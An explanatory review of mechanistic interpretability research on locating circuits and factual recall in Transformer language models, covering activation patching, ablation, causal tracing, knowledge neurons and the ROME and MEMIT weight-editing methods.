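# Can mechanistic interpretability locate and disable the circuits behind bad behaviour and factual knowledge in language models?

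## What does it mean to locate and disable a circuit?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's output in terms of its internal parts. A language model learns from data, and no programmer writes the rules it uses, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

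Part of the field's appeal is that if toxic language, or a wrong answer about a footballer, depends on a small, identifiable set of components, an engineer could disable or rewrite them without changing the rest of the model. This plan depends on three claims that people often confuse: that a component matters to the behaviour, that no other component does, and that removing it makes the model behave well. An experiment can establish the first claim without establishing the other two.

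### The model as a graph

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Most language models are Transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers), then update these vectors layer by layer.

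Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions. For example, a head at the end of a sentence can attend to an earlier name, meaning it gives that position a large weight, and copy something about the name forward. The MLP processes each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key that determines which inputs activate the neuron and a value that the neuron then adds to the model's running state.

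That running state is the residual stream. No component overwrites it. Heads and MLP layers only add to it, so that at every position

state after a layer = state before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Because the state is a sum, the output of the MLP layer in layer 2 is one term in the input to a head in layer 9, so it reaches that head directly as well as through the layers in between. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output forms part of another's input. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, did this for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, plus the input and the output, make 158 nodes. An edge connects every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, which cannot receive each other's output, so the graph has 11,611 edges.

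How the graph is drawn is partly a matter of choice, so "a handful of connections" means little unless one knows which graph they belong to. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives each input of a head its own edges, which makes around 32,500 edges for the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats every neuron as a node, which gives between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes for models of a few billion parameters. Using whole heads and MLP layers as nodes would have given at most 1,188.

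### A worked example

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, which is how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the correct name, the indirect object "Mary", to "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the computation back from the output and found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one and record that the name is repeated. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of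 the sentence, where it shifts the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead for the correct name. However, they left all the MLP layers in place, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

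### Activation patching

To find a circuit, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. The usual method is activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the same model.

1. Clean run: the model receives a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". The experimenter saves the output of every component of interest.
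2. Corrupted run: the model receives a matched prompt with another answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", and "Paris" loses its lead to "Rome".
3. Patched run: the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.

If "Paris" recovers, that component carried information that separates the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Repeating the patched run for each component in turn gives a map of the model. To compare components, researchers usually normalise the result:

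indirect effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The effect is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, so patching this one component restored half of the probability lost to the corruption. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored all of the lost probability. Scores can also fall outside that range, for instance below 0 when a patch lowers the probability further.

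This procedure leaves several choices to the researcher, including which quantity to measure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers to the probability of the right answer. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit can raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so the same contribution can look trivial in one experiment and decisive in another.

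The choice of corrupted prompt matters more, since patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can reveal where the model handles the person, but not what makes the answer a country, because that is the same in both runs. How the prompt is corrupted also changes the result. Causal tracing, a form of patching used in much of the work on stored facts, adds random noise to the subject, while other experiments substitute a different name. When Zhang and Nanda tried both on the indirect object task, the two methods identified different sets of heads, and with logit difference as the measure, each found only one of the three Name Mover Heads. To find these heads, Wang and colleagues had needed much manual inspection and a more targeted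 technique, path patching, which alters what one component passes to another and leaves its other outputs alone.

### Ablation, of nodes and of edges

Ablation replaces a component's output with something that should carry no useful information. Zero ablation simply sets the output to zero, but the component may never produce that value, and later components may depend on its usual average as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes that average, computed over a reference set of inputs. It removes only the information that varies within the set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over their original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Resample ablation inserts the value from another input, which is the same operation as patching from a corrupted run into a clean one. It keeps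 the internal values realistic but gives the model real information about the wrong sentence.

These options give different results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports lower scores for the indirect object circuit under resample ablation than under mean ablation, though the gap was statistically clear only when whole nodes were ablated. Chen and colleagues saw a larger effect with ACDC, an automatic search that deletes edges one at a time and keeps each deletion that barely changes the output. With the same threshold on the same task, ACDC returned circuits of about 353 edges when it replaced the deleted edges' values with values from other inputs, and about 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

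Ablating a node removes its output from the input of every component that receives it. Ablating an edge removes that output from only one component's input. The experimenter replaces one term in the sum that forms this input, and every other component still receives the original output. Ablating edges is therefore more precise, and scoring a circuit by its edges is a stricter test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring a circuit that consists of selected edges. One keeps only those edges. The other, which is common practice, keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has a selected edge, including edges that the search had rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

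### Why one neuron can serve several functions

Sharkey and colleagues review many studies which found that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a property known as polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition. A vector space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features of the text are present at any moment, a network can give each feature its own nearly independent direction and so represent many more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many features, and switching it off disturbs them all.

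Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five models, then used ablation to test how specific each circuit was to its task. When the circuits were made of heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on how they scored importance. With single neurons the gap was 27 to 29 points, so those circuits were far more task-specific. But the neurons in them varied greatly between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up around 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP layers. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to separate overlapping features, gave results similar to those for neurons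 in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

### Necessary and sufficient

A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour with the rest of the model ablated, and necessary if ablating the set stops the behaviour. If a lamp has two wires in parallel, each wire is sufficient to light it but neither is necessary, so cutting one correctly traced wire leaves the lamp lit.

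Patching has the same asymmetry. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If C needs only one, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does not break it. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss A in one of these two cases.

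Li and colleagues distinguish a circuit from a cut in the model's graph. A circuit in the usual sense contains a path from input to output and reproduces the behaviour. Stopping the behaviour requires a cut, a set of edges that interrupts every path. A successful cut can be tiny and reveal almost nothing about how the behaviour works. Even a faithful circuit can be a poor guide to where to cut, as the indirect object circuit shows. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all its Name Mover Heads in the full model, the lead for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated (an instance of self-repair). They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to test whether the two would degrade by the same amount. For sets of heads chosen to expose a difference, the gap reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original lead.

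Chen and colleagues found a path of three edges that scores 86.7% on the same task with every other edge set to zero. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one head in layer 10 to the output. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. The model evidently needs at least two of the three edges to do the task reliably, but no particular one. It is also doubtful that the path shows how the model normally does the task. If the two papers number heads the same way, Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. Without its other inputs, the head may simply lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead.

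### Six tests

An attempt to disable a behaviour or change a fact should first work on the prompts it was designed for. This is *efficacy*, and it is the easiest test to pass, because even breaking a model so that it produces only gibberish would stop it from insulting anyone. *Generalisation* is whether the change carries over to new wordings and new cases. If a model no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" but still answers correctly when someone asks which city to visit to see the tower, the fact is still there. *Specificity* is whether everything else has stayed the same. Li and colleagues define it strictly, as no loss of performance on any behaviour that shares no inputs with the target. Researchers can't check every behaviour, so they check a sample, often ordinary web text or a set of neighbouring facts. A good score is more reassuring when the sample is broader.

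Removing 10% of almost any network does some damage, so a *comparison with random components* tests whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing other parts. Li and Subramani ablate a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, drawn from outside the circuit, and count only the extra damage from ablating the circuit. If a model scores 80% intact, 70% after the random ablation and 30% after the circuit ablation, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 30) / 80, or 0.5. Published circuits vary in how well they compare with random ones. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), the indirect object circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model, whereas a circuit for completing Python documentation beat random circuits at 30% of the model's size.

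*Uniqueness of the site* is the claim that a component is the only place that matters. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty on every edge they had already used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of their union. Both scored 100%. After twenty such searches, only 11 edges were common to all the circuits. Most discovery methods would miss this because they average over a whole dataset and return a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods have no step for checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way.

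Two circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using rarer or more common tokens as input. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and the researchers could swap internal states between the conditions without disrupting the computation. The same tests did detect a difference on a synthetic task whose two rules used different components. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour still has to deal with the alternative edges, because they can support it whether or not they form a separate mechanism.

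The last test is *resistance to relearning*. The experimenter trains the altered model briefly on a small amount of related data and checks whether the old fact or behaviour returns. If it returns much faster than a model with no previous exposure could learn it, the intervention had blocked access to something that was still in the weights. A model can pass the other five tests and still fail this one after a few minutes of training.

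## Where in a Transformer is a fact recalled?

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model has to supply it from its weights. In the indirect object task, the answer is already in the sentence, and attention heads only have to find and copy it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to look for the point where an answer like "Seattle" enters the computation. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network supply it while processing the last token of the subject's name. Later studies largely confirm that this token matters, but they agree less about which layers are involved and whether the MLP layers or the attention heads hold the fact.

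### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). They collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, and they repeated each run with ten noise samples. The average probability of the correct object fell from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they call the total effect and report as 18.6 percentage points.

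They then restored one state at a time (the residual stream at one token after one layer) and let the rest of the computation continue from the corrupted input. Restoring a state at either of two sites recovered much of the lost probability. The late site is the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. The early site is the last subject token in the middle layers. Each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this token is the first with access to the whole name.

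Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately to see which kind of layer had written the information. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

| What they restored | Where | Average gain (percentage points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
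| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | about 8 | 43% |

In a further test, they restored a state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. The low-layer states evidently help produce the answer only after the middle MLP layers process them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no comparable difference.

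From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer receives a representation of the subject and adds some memorised information about it, and that attention in the upper layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer.

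Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar, though attention in the first layers seemed to contribute more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites, with a weaker early peak, in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), however, attributes recall to early attention layers in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models.

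### What a trace leaves open

An embedding with this much noise added does not correspond to any word, so the later layers receive input unlike anything in training. Some of the measured effect may come from this unfamiliar input. Meng and colleagues tried uniform noise, and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings. They also corrupted the token after the subject. The early site appeared each time, with smaller effects. But all these variants replace the subject with random vectors, and Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggests that substituting a real name could give a different map.

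The ten-layer windows make the location imprecise. A window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, and the gain from restoring all ten doesn't show which of them are needed. The rows of the table are also hard to compare, since the first is for restoring one vector and the others are for restoring ten.

More fundamentally, a state can carry information that other parts of the model stored. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 restores everything written at that position up to that layer. The trace shows that the model by then has enough information to recover much of the answer. That information could be the answer itself, or a representation of the subject clear enough for later layers to look the answer up. Either way, the trace does not identify the weights that hold the fact.

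Tracing also can't find the components that process the relation, because the relation's wording is the same in both runs. The averages hide exceptions, too. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". In these cases, the rest of the name adds little information to the first word.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

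The idea that MLP layers store facts is older than causal tracing. As Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recount in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Mor Geva and others proposed in 2021 that an MLP layer works like a key-value memory. If x is the layer's input, and neuron i has key kᵢ and value vᵢ, then, leaving out constant terms,

MLP(x) = σ(k₁ · x) v₁ + σ(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

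The dot product kᵢ · x measures how well the input matches the key. The nonlinear function σ mostly suppresses poor matches, and the layer adds up the values, each weighted by σ(kᵢ · x). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised example, in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large weight connects it to an output that means "in San Francisco".

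Meng and colleagues use a looser version of this idea. They treat the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory for many pairs of vectors, each with a key k and a value v, such that Wk ≈ v. The key is a pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, so a fact needs no neuron of its own, and one neuron can help store thousands of facts. Someone could delete a fact by switching off its neurons only if the fact had neurons of its own, as in the stricter version.

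MLP layers can store facts in principle. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) constructs MLPs that hold chosen key-value pairs without any training, but it describes the mechanism in trained language models as unclear.

### Does a fact have its own neurons?

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons in BERT, an early Transformer trained to fill in masked words. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For every neuron they increased its activation gradually from zero to its normal value w and added up the resulting changes in the probability P of the right answer:

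attribution = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation. They kept neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, in relative terms, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen simply for being highly active had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

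These numbers are less impressive than they first appear. Dai and colleagues found 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the selection threshold until the average fell between two and five. The integral equals P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero, so the method selects neurons by roughly the same effect that the suppression experiment then measures. The result of doubling the neurons' activations is better evidence. So is a test on web text, where the neurons were much more active in passages that mentioned both the subject and the object than in passages chosen for the subject alone.

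Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". Both were in the upper layers, where the method also finds the neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which isn't plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. Across the grammar tests, suppression changed at most 5.2% of the model's answers. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in how words occur together, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

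Part of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. Finding grammar with the same method undermines the claim that a handful of neurons contains a fact, although MLP layers could still hold both grammar and facts. An intervention that causes a relative drop of 29% and usually leaves the answer unchanged would also be a poor way to delete a fact. Niu and colleagues also ran causal traces on grammatical agreement and could not distinguish an early site from a late one. They report that many individual facts lack this distinction too.

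Redundancy is one reason suppressing a few neurons may do little. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of "degenerate" knowledge neurons. Suppressing either neuron in a pair barely affects the answer, but suppressing both lowers its probability significantly. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore miss these pairs.

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers of a pretrained model, which converted the tokens of a name into a representation of the right sport with 86% accuracy. This showed where the lookup happened and what its inputs and outputs were, but the researchers say they mostly failed at their more ambitious goal of explaining how the neurons performed it. One obstacle is superposition. Another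 is that facts of this kind are nearly pure memorisation. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so there may be no simpler rule that links names to sports.

### Enrichment, then extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information travels from the subject to the answer. Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked it selectively, a method they call attention knockout. At chosen layers, they set the attention from the last position to the subject's tokens to zero and measured the effect on the model's answer. They used around 1,200 facts for each model, and blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

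Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject. Causal tracing with noise on the subject could not have shown this order.

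Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's representation contains by the time information from it reaches the last position. They converted the state at the last subject token into scores over the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, far more than at other positions. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this token cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They call this process enrichment, because early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to its representation before the model selects one. This supports Meng and colleagues on the role of MLP layers but places much of their contribution to recall earlier in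 the network. However, the measure counts related words, so it can't show that the model lost the particular fact needed to complete the prompt.

The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When attention extracted an answer, that answer had ranked only around 1,000th in the subject's representation, so the heads had greatly promoted it and not just copied the most prominent word. Some heads may also store facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head directly linked a token of the subject to the answer. These results suggest that attention sometimes contributes part of the fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had proposed that it copies what MLP layers recall.

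*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the heads involved into three types. Subject heads attend to the subject and extract facts about it, including ones that don't answer the prompt. Relation heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of answers of the right kind, whether or not they are correct. Mixed heads do both. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", subject heads would raise the scores of words associated with Jordan, relation heads would raise the scores of sports, and both would raise the score of "basketball".

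### Some relations are nearly linear

If the enriched subject contains many facts, the model needs a way to select the right one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a single linear map approximates everything the model does between the subject's middle-layer state s and the final state from which it reads the object:

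object state ≈ βWs + b

They calculated the matrix W and the vector b for each relation from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s alter the final state. The constant β corrects W's underestimate of the size of the change. If the approximation holds, the map for "plays the instrument" should take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and also work for musicians outside the eight examples.

The main experiments used GPT-J and 47 relations. The map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects in 48% of the relations, but it failed badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of those answers. The map tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. There may be too many such names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

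Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the map describes. They inverted the map to calculate what to add to the state for Miles Davis to change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", then added it and checked the output. For almost every relation, such edits produced the intended answer more often than the map had correctly predicted the model's answers, so a rough description of how the model decodes a relation can evidently be good enough to control its answers.

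The same maps can detect a fact that the model doesn't state. Hernandez and colleagues told GPT-J twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked it for the capital. Across 11,891 prompts of this type, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. When they applied the map to the model's internal states at the subject, the map's top answer was correct 54% of the time. A wrong answer from the model is therefore weak evidence that a fact is gone.

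More recent models show similar variation between relations. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) covers 28 relations in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The better a linear map fitted a relation's internal representations, the more often Hernandez and colleagues' type of map reproduced the model's correct answers, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90.

### Knowledge circuits and alternative routes

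In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues searched for whole circuits for facts, including both attention heads and MLP layers. They used ACDC with zero ablation on GPT-2 Medium and built one circuit for each type of fact. In the circuit for "The official language of France is French", one head in layer 14 attends to "language". Another attends to "France", and its output already contains the answer. The MLP in layer 17 combines their outputs at the end of the prompt, and from there on "French" is the top-ranked token. This MLP therefore helps to select the answer, a role missing from the simple account in which MLP layers store facts and attention heads copy them.

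The circuits kept over 70% of the model's performance on average with less than 10% of its graph, whereas random circuits of the same size scored zero. Results varied widely between facts. The circuit for a country's language retained full performance on the facts used to find it, but the circuit for the colour inside a fruit retained 20%. An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the top ten tokens. On new countries, the language circuit scored 0.75 and the full model 0.16. Yao and colleagues suggest this may be because the circuit removes noise from other components, but a circuit that promoted common languages for every country could also do well on this measure.

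Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how newer models process the subject's tokens, using 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first froze the subject's representation after a given layer and fed the frozen version to all later layers. If the model still answered correctly, it needed no further processing of the subject. On average, this processing could stop at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with earlier evidence that enrichment finishes well before the end of the network.

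To find which of the earlier layers were necessary, Hochman and colleagues skipped as many as possible and gave the skipped layers the states of another subject, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel. The remaining path had 5.9 steps on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. A third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. They conclude that the common view that specific MLP layers store facts is "simplistic and misleading". Their evidence against a single storage layer is strong, but Meng and colleagues had already needed ten layers at once to get a clear MLP effect. The experiment also keeps or skips whole layers, including attention, so it doesn't test whether the MLPs store the facts.

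The larger challenge to localisation is that a fact usually has more than one working path. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to use later layers, they found a different working path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18, and deeper still when the skipped layers received an earlier state of the same subject instead of another subject's state. So the depth at which a fact appears to become available depends partly on which state the experimenter gives the skipped layers. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these alternative paths when nobody intervenes. Even if the models normally don't, disabling the usual path might not be enough to make a fact inaccessible.

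## Does knowing where a fact is recalled show where to change it?

To make GPT-2 XL complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris", an engineer has to decide which weights to change. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues tested this by rewriting one of those layers with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME usually makes the model give the new answer. But it also works in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model had stored that fact. Edits also cause damage that the first tests missed.

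### Writing one fact into a matrix

ROME treats an MLP layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the neurons' activations) into a value Wk, and it assumes that training fitted W to many such pairs as closely as possible. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, the best-fitting W minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², which requires

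WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is, up to scale, the covariance of the stored keys (without subtracting their mean), and it shows which directions are most common among them. Nobody has a list of the keys GPT-2 XL learned, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the model's activations on Wikipedia text.

To insert a fact with key k\* and value v\*, ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives

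ŴC = VKᵀ + Lk\*ᵀ

for some vector L. Subtracting the first equation leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Lk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this means

Ŵ = W + L(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

and the constraint then determines L:

L = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the value the engineer wants the layer to return minus the value it returns now. The denominator is a single number that scales this difference. The update is a column vector times a row vector, which is a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

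To make a key that identifies the subject, Meng and colleagues generate 50 short random passages, put the subject's name at the end of each, and average the layer's activations at the last subject token. They find the value by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The search can return any vector that produces the desired output, whether or not it resembles what training would have stored.

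A layer with two neurons and two outputs shows what the update does. Let W and C be the identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself, and let the edit map the key k\* = (1, 0) to the value v\* = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0) and L = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
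| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its value changes by 0.6 × L. In general, an edit adds (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk × L to the value of any other key k. Side effects are therefore larger for keys that overlap more with the edited one, and for edits whose new value is further from the old one. C⁻¹ shifts the update away from directions common among the stored keys, but it can't avoid all of them if the layer stores more facts than it has neurons.

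The last subject token comes before the words that express the relation, so the layer computes the same key there for "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by". An edit to the Space Needle's location therefore changes the layer's output equally in both sentences. For the edit to affect only the location, later layers have to use the change in the first sentence but not in the second.

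### What CounterFact measures

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false version in which the object is different. They chose false objects to which the model assigns a low probability, because one that is already probable is easy to insert. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the false object is more probable than the true one. Generalisation is the same percentage on reworded prompts. Specificity is how often the true object remains more probable for similar subjects that share it, such as other places in Seattle when the edit moves a landmark out of the city. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor result lowers it sharply.

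| GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| ROME, one edit at a time on a fresh model | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in one model | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits in one model | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

For single edits, ROME was much better than the alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J reached an efficacy of 100% but a specificity of only 10.3%, because the model also gave the new answer for most similar subjects. Editing knowledge neurons raised GPT-2 XL's efficacy only from 22.2% to 28.7%. ROME's changes also carried over into longer text. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

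However, CounterFact's main scores only compare the probabilities of two objects. An edit counts as a success if the new object rises to 3% and the old one falls to 2%, even if the model would output something else. The specificity prompts are all about other subjects, so they can't detect damage to other facts about the edited subject, where the shared key makes damage most likely.

### Thousands of edits at once

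Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches. Their version, MEMIT, drops the requirement that each new fact fit exactly and minimises the total error on old and new pairs together. If K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the differences between the desired values and the current ones, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ equal to the identity, this moves the value of (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target.

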